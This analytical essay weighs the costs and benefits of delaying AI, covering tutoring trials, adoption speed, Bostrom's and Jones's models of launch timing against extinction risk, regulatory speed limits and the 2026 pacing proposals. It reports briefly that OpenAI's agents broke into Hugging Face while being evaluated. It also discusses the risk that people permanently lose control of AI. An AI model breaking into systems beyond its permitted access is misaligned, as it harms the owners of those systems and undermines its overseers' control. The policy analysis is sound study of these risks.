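Schools can use an AI tutor without waiting for an eight-year trial, and current models have far more mathematical ability than school lessons require. Yet three randomised trials published in 2026 reached very different results.

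Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and is more than students there typically gain in a year. The strongest students benefited most. Because Google makes the tutor, an independent trial would be more convincing.

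*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested the learning website Khan Academy with a built-in AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students rarely used the tutor, so a more capable one would probably have made little difference.

The third trial, reported by Liu and colleagues (2026) in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...*, studied 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile, so a delay to that tutor would have helped the students.

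The trials differed in country, tutor and how students used the tutor, as well as in students' ages, so they don't prove that AI tutors work for children and fail for adults. But teachers led the lessons in the only trial with a large gain. A school that gets an AI tutor a year early and leaves students to use it on their own may gain nothing from the extra year, or may be worse off. It would benefit more from finding out what the teachers in Sierra Leone did.

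### The dispute over diffusion

Amodei describes AI models improving fast and adoption following behind, also fast "but not infinitely fast". A programmer at a start-up can begin using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, almost at once. At a large food company, the legal and security teams have to approve it, executives have to justify the cost, and managers have to introduce it to thousands of staff. Amodei thinks it could take a year or two, and perhaps as many as five, for AI to earn trillions of dollars even after it can match a "country of geniuses in a data center".

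If he is right, many companies are not yet making full use of the models they already have. They would then lose little from a short delay to the next model, as long as they spent the time learning to use the current one.

Patel calls slow diffusion an excuse for models that can't yet do the job. Companies routinely hire people, he says, even though a new employee takes months to learn the work and may turn out to be a bad choice. An AI can read all of a company's messages in minutes, and one that works well can be copied, so an AI that could replace an employee should be easier to adopt than a person. He still pays people to choose clips from his interviews because models do the task moderately well but don't improve with months of feedback. If he is right, companies would adopt better models faster, and delaying those models would forgo more benefits than today's slow uptake suggests.

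There is evidence for both explanations. Amodei says that companies adopted Claude Code much faster than Anthropic's earlier products because it was more useful, which supports Patel. But models improved greatly between McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys, while the share of organisations reporting any profit from AI hardly changed, which supports Amodei. So does the fact that some organisations gained far more than others even though they could all buy the same models. For now, Amodei's explanation seems to fit most companies better, while Patel's seems to fit jobs that depend on long experience.

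Slow adoption may also reduce AI's benefits more than the late release of any model. The Census measure of AI use rose from 17.3% of businesses in November 2025 to 24.6% less than 11 months later. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will take about three more years to reach half of all businesses. Making adoption 20% faster would bring that date forward by about six months, which is as much as a six-month delay to a model could push it back.

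Amodei is most worried about poor countries. Polio vaccines have existed for more than 50 years, but health workers are still trying to eradicate the disease in remote areas. He expects wealthy countries to get new cures fairly reliably, because companies can make money from them, but doubts that markets alone will deliver them to poor countries. Delivering a cure there could take much longer than any delay to the AI that discovered it.

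Delaying a model can still delay its benefits, because a company that starts to reorganise only when a better model arrives will finish later if the model is late.

### Which delays would postpone which benefits

The table covers delays of about six months under present conditions. A legal delay here means a regulator has to approve an AI model or its use, except in the two drug rows, where it means slower approval of trials or medicines.

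| Benefit | Main constraint | Late compute | Late release | Legal delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | AI capability | Postpones them | Postpones only outsiders' own work with the model | No effect unless the law covers internal use |
| Drugs not yet designed | Length of trials | Postpones them by perhaps 0–3 months, sometimes 6 | The same, unless drug companies get early access | Postpones them, often in full |
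| Drugs already in trials | Recruitment and follow-up | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Postpones them, often in full |
| Programming at companies that adopt AI quickly | AI capability and cost | Postpones gains and may raise prices | Postpones gains | Postpones gains if the rule covers coding tools |
| Office work at most other companies | Reorganisation and skills | Little effect for now | Little effect for now | Postpones gains only where companies are ready |
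| Tutoring | How teachers and students use it | Little effect | Little effect | Postpones gains in some schools and harm in others |

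## Weighing lives lost to waiting against the risk of catastrophe

When a drug or tutoring program is delayed, people lose some months of a known benefit. The calculation is different for superintelligence, which some people expect to cure ageing and others expect to kill everyone. If both are possible, how long we should wait depends heavily on whose lives count.

### Why a very long future favours waiting

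In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out what looks like an overwhelming case for settling space quickly. The supercluster of galaxies around Earth has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, about 10^23 potential lives would be lost for every century that settlement is delayed, or more than ten trillion a second. On the impersonal view, which counts people who may or may not come to exist as well as people who already do, settling space one second sooner would then seem to do more good than almost any charity.

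Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years and each year were equally valuable, one percentage point of extinction risk would reduce its expected value by 1%, as much as a delay of 10 million years would. Galaxies last for several billion years, so by this reasoning cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

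The figure is smaller if the future is shorter. If humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years, cutting the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a century of delay. If humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, its expected future is 1,000 years and the same cut is worth ten years of delay. Even then, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the AI risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

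Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that this reasoning fails on the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Those people may die of old age before the benefits arrive, so someone who holds this view has to balance speed against safety. Bostrom returned to this problem in 2026.

### Counting only people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Other writers had compared it to Russian roulette, but a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

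His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He gives the average person 40 more years of life, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's annual chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Someone with that chance of dying every year would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability P of failure, launching raises life expectancy when:

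**(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40, so P < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%**

If success added only 20 years, people could expect 60 years instead of 40, and the threshold would drop to 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 66.7%.

A 97% threshold doesn't mean people should launch at a 90% risk. They may do much better by waiting until the risk falls, just as a patient may wait for a more skilful surgeon.

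### How long to wait

A simplified version of the timing problem looks only at the chance that someone alive today lives until the launch and then survives it. Let m be the annual death rate, and let k be the proportional rate at which safety research reduces the risk P. Another year of waiting lowers the risk by about kP. It also costs m × (1 − P), because some people die during that year and miss a launch that would have gone well with probability 1 − P. The best time to launch is when the gain and the cost are equal:

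**kP = m(1 − P), so P = m/(k + m)**

A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. If the risk starts at 50%, the rule gives:

| Rate at which the risk falls (k) | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait | Chance that someone alive today survives both the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 71%, so at once | None | 50% |
| 5% a year | 33% | About 8 years | 54% |
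| 10% a year | 20% | About 9 years | 64% |
| 50% a year | 5% | About 5 years | 85% |

At k = 10%, the first year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points of risk, while the loss from delay is equivalent to 1.25 points. Once the risk has fallen to 20%, the gain and loss from another year are equal, at 2 points each. The best wait is longest when research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and very fast research soon reduces the risk enough to proceed.

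The rule sets a level of risk rather than a date, so people who repeat the calculation every year will not keep postponing the launch, as long as the risk actually falls.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses a fuller formula, which also counts the years people live before the launch and the deaths that continue after a success. These are some of its results:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
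|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

For a starting risk of 50%, the simple rule comes close. It gives 9.2 years instead of 9.4 when the risk falls at a rate of 10% a year, and 4.7 instead of 3.9 at a rate of 50%. The second gap is mostly due to a difference in how the rate is defined, since a continuous rate of 50% removes only 39% of the risk in a year.

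Both versions also make a more serious simplification by assuming a constant death rate of 2.5%. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The average person has about 40 years left, but most people will die towards the end of those years, so a short wait leads to far fewer deaths than the formula implies. With a death rate of 0.75%, k = 10% and a starting risk of 50%, the simple rule gives a wait of almost 20 years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but it should be well above nine years.

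The same rule applies to the impersonal view if m is the annual chance that humanity goes extinct from causes other than AI. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this trade-off. If that chance is 0.1% and k is again 10%, humanity should wait until the risk from AI falls to about 1%, which takes 39 years from a starting risk of 50%. Much of the disagreement about a pause may therefore come from whether m is the chance of a person dying or of humanity going extinct.

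### Discounting and better lives

So far a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as a year of life now. With a discount rate of 3%, a benefit loses half its weight for about every 23 years it is delayed. The 1,400-year life expectancy is then worth 33 years, and the ordinary 40 years are worth 18. Success therefore makes life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable, and the threshold in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to 44%.

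Bostrom then makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life today, which pushes the other way. Finally, he lets each extra year of life be worth a little less than the one before. Few people would toss a coin that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. For a starting risk of 50%, these changes have the following effects, each added to the ones before:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Basic model | With 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Extra years also worth less |
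|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

These choices hardly affect the best time to launch when safety research progresses quickly, but when it is slow, they can change the answer from launching immediately to waiting decades. Advocates of speed can't settle the matter by pointing to how good the future could be. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk is below about 34% even if life after launch would be infinitely good, because waiting makes them more likely to reach it.

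The risk at launch is still very high. In the last column of the table, the chance that the launch kills everyone is 20.6% if research removes 10% of the risk a year, and 47.9% if it removes 1%.

### Pausing late instead of early

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have the finished system, because they can then test it and use it to help with their work. In his example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

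With these numbers, a risk of 50% drops to about 26% in the first 16 months. After that, research lowers the risk too slowly to justify waiting, so the best pause is about 16 months. A risk of 80% drops only to about 42% in the same time, which is still high enough to justify waiting through the next five years as well.

This gives an argument for speeding up the earlier stages, and Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk in each of those years. If the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan in the model is to skip all five years and then pause for 16 months. If the starting risk is 80%, skipping any of those years no longer helps.

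If he is right, a developer that holds back a finished model delays AI at the right time, unlike a shortage of datacentres. But he chose the rates to illustrate the idea, without measurements. He also assumes that the system is harmless until launch, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them. And rivals may not wait while a developer tests its model.

### Faster growth or longer lives

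*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) first considers gains in wealth rather than lifespan. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of running it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. Running AI for another year then brings a gain equivalent to 10% of consumption and an expected loss equivalent to 6% (1% × 6), so it is worth the risk. If the annual chance of extinction is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and people should never switch the AI on.

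As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. In this model they should stop the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on γ (gamma), economists' measure of how quickly the returns to consumption diminish.

At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. At γ = 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American's life today is 6, even infinite wealth raises wellbeing only to 7. People should then stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total extinction risk of 4%.

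Jones also considers a single choice between using AI for ever and never using it, with all the extinction risk at the start. He finds the highest risk worth taking:

| What AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth a year, and death rates halve | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption at once, and death rates halve | 95% | 30% | 27% |

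Raising wellbeing from 6 to 7 justifies a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. But even without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and bring people closer to the ceiling, which halves the maximum risk to 7.1%.

Longer lives matter far more than greater wealth at γ = 2 or 3. Halving death rates raises life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and the benefit of extra years isn't capped the way the benefit of extra money is. An AI that made everyone rich without curing anything would therefore justify very little extinction risk.

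Jones also lowers the discount rate so that later generations count for more. With infinite consumption, γ = 2 and no change in death rates, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If death rates halve, the lower discount rate instead raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. This seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 conclusion, but Jones's planner has to choose between AI now and shorter lives for ever. If people can wait for safer AI and still get the longer lives, there is no reason to accept a 91% chance of extinction.

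Jones accepts that delaying may be best while the risk can still fall, but he doesn't model this. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds a six-month pause that reduces the annual extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, in a world where AI would bring 30% growth. In most cases the pause does slightly more harm than good, because it delays the growth. The losses are around 0.4% of the value of the future, while the largest gain is 3.3%, so someone unsure which case applies might still want the pause. Houlden later found an error in a separate calculation of the best length for a pause, and the corrected code favours pausing in more cases.

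### Would anyone accept the 97% deal?

Bostrom notes that P can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A critic used this to restate the 97% threshold as a deal in which 97% of people die for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. If a lottery picks the survivors, each person has the same 3% chance as in the original gamble, so the model assigns both the same value. Almost everyone would consider the deal monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the original gamble is worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive to have children.

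Bostrom replied that the 97% figure is only the level of risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and that he doesn't call such a risk acceptable. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected results are the same. Some people also object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance.

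His first point is a good answer to the number, but the objection also applies to his more careful models. A launch at a 20.6% risk corresponds to killing about 1.7 billion people so that the rest can live much longer. The second point is less convincing, because a developer that launches a system with a known one-in-five chance of killing everyone is not just letting events take their course. Jones recognises a similar problem in his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people see extinction as worse, which would justify more caution.

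Death may also not be the worst outcome. Whoever controls a superintelligence could keep other people in permanent servitude, or a misaligned system could make them suffer. If failure left people with lives as long as those after a success, but as bad as those would be good, the 97% threshold would fall to just under 49%. However, Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make some failures less severe than the model assumes.

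### Leaving out future people

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to the choice of whom to count. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, promoting the bold claim that the world should hurry but retreating, when challenged, to the modest claim that it should hurry if only existing people matter. He also argues that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, since many care what happens to humanity after they die.

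A little concern for later generations changes the result a lot. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the selfish optimum is to launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of 6%.

It is hard to say how much people really care about future generations. Governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, but they also run up debts for their successors to pay and spend far more on current citizens than on preventing distant disasters. Bostrom defended his approach on these grounds. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a sensible mixture of moral views and is worth working out separately, though he doesn't hold it as his complete moral view.

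Häggström is right that readers could easily take the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan as advice to hurry, even though Bostrom says his analysis supports no particular policy. But the results can also favour a long delay, so it is misleading to call them a case for full speed. For someone who puts the current risk at 50% and expects research to remove a tenth of it each year, the optimal delay in the basic table is about nine years, far longer than any hold, moratorium or approval rule now in force.

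### Consent

Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, although surgeons ask for it before operating and a launch would put everyone's life at risk. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The example supports asking people before risking their lives, but it is a poor guide to how they would answer, because the benefit is so small. For a passenger with 40 years to live, a 1% risk of death reduces life expectancy by nearly five months, all to save five minutes. A dying passenger who needed to reach a hospital might tell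 the driver to jump.

People would also disagree about when to launch, for good reasons. If the risk starts at 50% and k is 10%, the simple rule implies that someone with a 10% annual chance of dying should want the launch at once, while someone with a 1% chance should want to wait 17 years. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose and more to gain from a gamble, so Bostrom argues that a policy of giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. But the old and the sick may also care about their grandchildren, and a healthy young person may want a cure for a dying parent.

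A vote could not satisfy everyone. If a majority chose to wait, people who died in the meantime would not have consented to the delay either. This weakens the case for treating delay as the neutral option, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide for everyone.

### Doubts about the 1,400 years

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But it might be unable to stop ageing at all. Slow clinical trials are a smaller problem for his argument. If the treatments arrived ten years after the launch, about 22% of people would die before then at a death rate of 2.5% a year, but the threshold would still be above 96%.

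The chance that the treatments never come matters much more, especially together with discounting. Suppose a successful launch either brings 1,400-year lives or leaves everyone with the usual 40 years. The highest risk worth taking in the now-or-never choice is then:

| Chance that a successful launch brings 1,400-year lives | Without discounting | With 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
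| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Someone who thinks radical life extension is unlikely and cares somewhat less about the distant future should therefore accept only a small risk of catastrophe, even if they count only people alive today. The acceptable risk would be higher if superintelligence also made ordinary lives much better.

Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best launch date back considerably, and he tests what happens if death rates fall sharply before the launch. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, although it could greatly reduce the number of lives lost to waiting. If ordinary medical progress halved the death rate from 2.5% to 1.25%, the wait under the simple rule would grow from 9 years to 15 for a starting risk of 50% and k = 10%. The launch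 would then go ahead at a risk of 11% instead of 20%.

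## Rules for slowing down when the danger is uncertain

Bostrom's timing rules depend on how likely a new AI system is to cause a catastrophe and how quickly research reduces that risk. Nobody knows either number, so a government that wants to slow AI down has to write its rules without them. It can adjust the rules as evidence comes in, but getting the evidence has downsides too.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

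*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of learning about a technology's dangers. Learning by waiting happens over time, as researchers finish studies and slow side effects appear, while learning by doing requires people to use the technology. Waiting postpones the benefits of a technology that may be safe, but using it may spread something dangerous that nobody can take back.

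Suppose a new AI system has a 90% chance of being safe. If it is safe and everyone uses it, it brings 10 units of benefit a year for the next ten years. If it is dangerous, releasing it to everyone causes a permanent loss of 500 units. The developer could also start with a trial for a tenth of users, which would bring a tenth of the benefit or a tenth of the loss. The expected values are:

| Policy | If the danger shows after a year, with or without use | If the danger shows only after a year of use |
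|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 40 | 40 |
| Wait a year, then release unless a danger has appeared | 81 | 31 |
| Run the trial for a year, then release unless a danger has appeared | 77 | 77 |

Waiting a year gives up one year of benefit, but it avoids the whole loss if the danger becomes clear in that time. If the danger can be discovered only by using the system, the developer learns nothing by waiting and releases an equally risky system a year late.

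The trial does well in both columns because it can do only limited harm. If a single misused copy could cause the full loss of 500 units, the trial would be worth 32, less than releasing the system to everyone, because the trial would carry the same risk and bring less benefit.

The economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes two earlier models that reach different conclusions about early use because they make different assumptions about how society learns a technology's risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Joshua Gans (2025) assumes that people learn by adopting the technology, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption.

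Different dangers from AI fit different models. Engineers could safely learn from early use of self-driving cars, but a system that escapes human control is closer to the case where even a trial could cause the full loss.

Researchers also learn little from waiting if they have nothing useful to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Koh and Sanguanmoo also think, in hindsight, that the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because developers learned a great deal by continuing and caused no significant harm.

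### Adaptive speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and the firm may know better than the regulator which it is. The firm is too willing to take risks, because it gains more than society does from success or suffers less from failure.

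An adaptive speed limit caps how far the firm may scale up by each date, and the cap depends on what the regulator has learned so far. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself with only her own information. The firm pays nothing to scale up to the cap but may not exceed it. In the example above, the cap for the first year would be zero users if the danger becomes clear with time alone. If the danger becomes clear only through use, and a tenth of users is the smallest trial that would reveal it, the cap would be a tenth of users.

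By the first theorem, no other rule, including a tax, gives society a better worst-case result than the cap. The regulator can't be sure what the firm knows or how much risk it likes. If the firm knows no more than she does, she can't improve on her own plan. A better-informed firm may choose to stay below the cap, but only if it has a reason to worry. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any reason that makes it hesitate is also a good enough reason for society to want caution.

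The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to her rule. She might announce a tax on scaling up and later find that a different rule would work better from then on. A firm that expects this may change its behaviour to influence the new rule. If the technology has a finite number of levels, then among rules with the same worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one she would never have reason to replace.

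These results assume a single firm and a regulator who acts in society's interest, knows how much benefit each level of the technology would bring if it were good and how much harm if it were bad, can see how far the firm has scaled up, and can stop it at the cap. The guarantee depends on how good the regulator's information is, so a poorly informed regulator might hold back a safe technology for years while following the best rule available to her. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

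### The pacing proposals of 2026

The idea of a speed limit gained support after OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

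A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Pacing means deliberately controlling when AI reaches given levels of capability. The employees warn that automated AI research could speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they don't ask for a slowdown now.

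In August the AI Futures Project proposed four ways to slow down American companies:

| Option | Example | What auditors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | That nobody is training or improving models |
| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How each company uses its compute |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models do AI research |
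| Cap on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

It recommended starting with the pause, which needs the least preparation, then choosing either minimum shares or older models, and eventually moving to the cap on risk. It also recommended that companies publish their safety research, because auditors would struggle to tell it apart from research that makes models more capable. A company that used compute meant for safety research to improve its models would then pay the full cost and have to share the results with its competitors.

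The cap on risk is the rule most directly tied to the danger, but it depends on assessors' opinions. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. The 1% figure is also extremely permissive compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

The group has since come to oppose relying on risk assessments for now. In November, Larsen and Dean set out its plan to slow AI by moving compute to other uses. Lifland (2026) confirms in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group would rather cap the compute companies use for AI research than block models that lack adequate safeguards.

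An August report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, was more cautious. It found good evidence that companies were automating AI research, but much less evidence of how far this would speed up AI or what dangers it would bring. METR's October assessment of Anthropic has since strengthened the evidence for a speed-up.

IFP wants the government to set thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to safety research, to serving customers or to new applications. People who doubt that AI will ever reach the thresholds could accept this plan, since it would have little downside if they were right. However, the AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

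In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause but calls for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait.

Lifland estimates that the longer wait, from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout, the first delay would be about two weeks and the second about four. Postponing one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because researchers would keep working in the meantime.

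Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer to wait 14 days per generation of Claude hardly worth discussing. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations follow once AI starts to improve itself, the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei himself wrote in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

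### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Li Gan, examines whether a government could promise to limit both the danger from AI and the length of the delay. The regulator in Gan's model knows that the technology is dangerous but not how quickly research can make it safer, whereas the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model doesn't know whether it is harmful.

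The scenario, from the AI Futures Project's August proposals, runs from the full automation of coding until AI outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

Gan measures the danger at any moment as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

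**hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)**

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves every later hazard. The danger of running a model builds up with each month of use, while the danger of advancing depends on how much capability rises. A developer that takes longer to make the same gains runs each model for longer without making the steps between them safer. The total danger goes up unless the developer learns something useful about safety in the extra time.

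The government promises to keep the hazard below a ceiling of about 4.9% a month for three leading companies together. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time a foreign rival would need to catch up. Gan then works out how productive safety research has to be:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from running the final model would be 2.82 a month, enough to cause a catastrophe within 11 days on average. This is about 57 times the ceiling.
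2. Reducing it to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If developers put all their compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17 months.
4. They have 30 months, made up of the usual 18 and the permitted delay of 12. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short, and no rule can keep both promises.

This is a minimum, because developers also need compute to improve their models.

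### Doing the safety research first

Gan's solution is to use the permitted delay at the start. For 12 months, developers put all their compute into safety research and don't make their models more capable. They then follow the development path they would otherwise have taken, exactly a year late.

The second stage leaves a lot of compute for safety because compute keeps growing. If it doubles every six months, developers have four times as much after a year. They can then do as much capability research with 12.5% of their compute as they could have done with 50% a year earlier. In the strictest version, the other 87.5% goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

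This version keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Users lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If research is as productive as assumed, developers can get a similar result much more cheaply:

| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Service value lost over five years | Service value lost over two years |
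|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute on safety | 69% of that | 8% | 13% | All |
| The same | As assumed | 2% | 13% | All |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute on safety | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

The five-year losses look small because compute and model quality keep improving. At full speed, services over five years are worth almost 14 times as much as those over the first two. But a five-year average hides the fact that someone who needs an AI-designed treatment within two years may still lose everything.

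The ceiling itself gives much weaker protection than these results suggest. If the hazard stayed just below it for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The risk falls to 8% only because the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

### Judgments in place of measurements

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that a month of research at the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard. He chose this figure so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, which is the AI Futures Project's guess at what a cap on risk could achieve. The model therefore can't show that safety research works, because its estimate of the benefit is based on that guess.

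The 75% starting risk is also a judgment, and it is high. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10%. The minimum productivity in his results stays the same at a lower starting risk only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If a government kept the ceiling at 4.9%, a lower starting risk would make it easier to meet.

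The policy also assumes that early safety research will still be useful for much stronger models. If Amodei's point about bacteria applies to today's models too, developers should wait until they have models closer to the dangerous systems. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves from the beginning to month 9. But starting at month 9 leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing immediately, so a government that isn't sure when to pause loses little by pausing early.

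### What developers do with the time

The same model shows how much depends on what developers do during a pause. A month's pause changes the total hazard by roughly:

**hazard removed = m × A − w**

Here m is the share of later hazard that a month of research removes, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard from running the existing model for another month. At the start of Gan's scenario, w is tiny and A is large, so m decides the result:

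| What developers do during a one-month pause at the start | Change in total hazard |
|---|---|
| Move all capability-research compute to safety | −18% |
| Keep the usual 5% of compute on safety | −8% |
| Use all compute to serve customers | −4% |
| Learn nothing | +0.2% |

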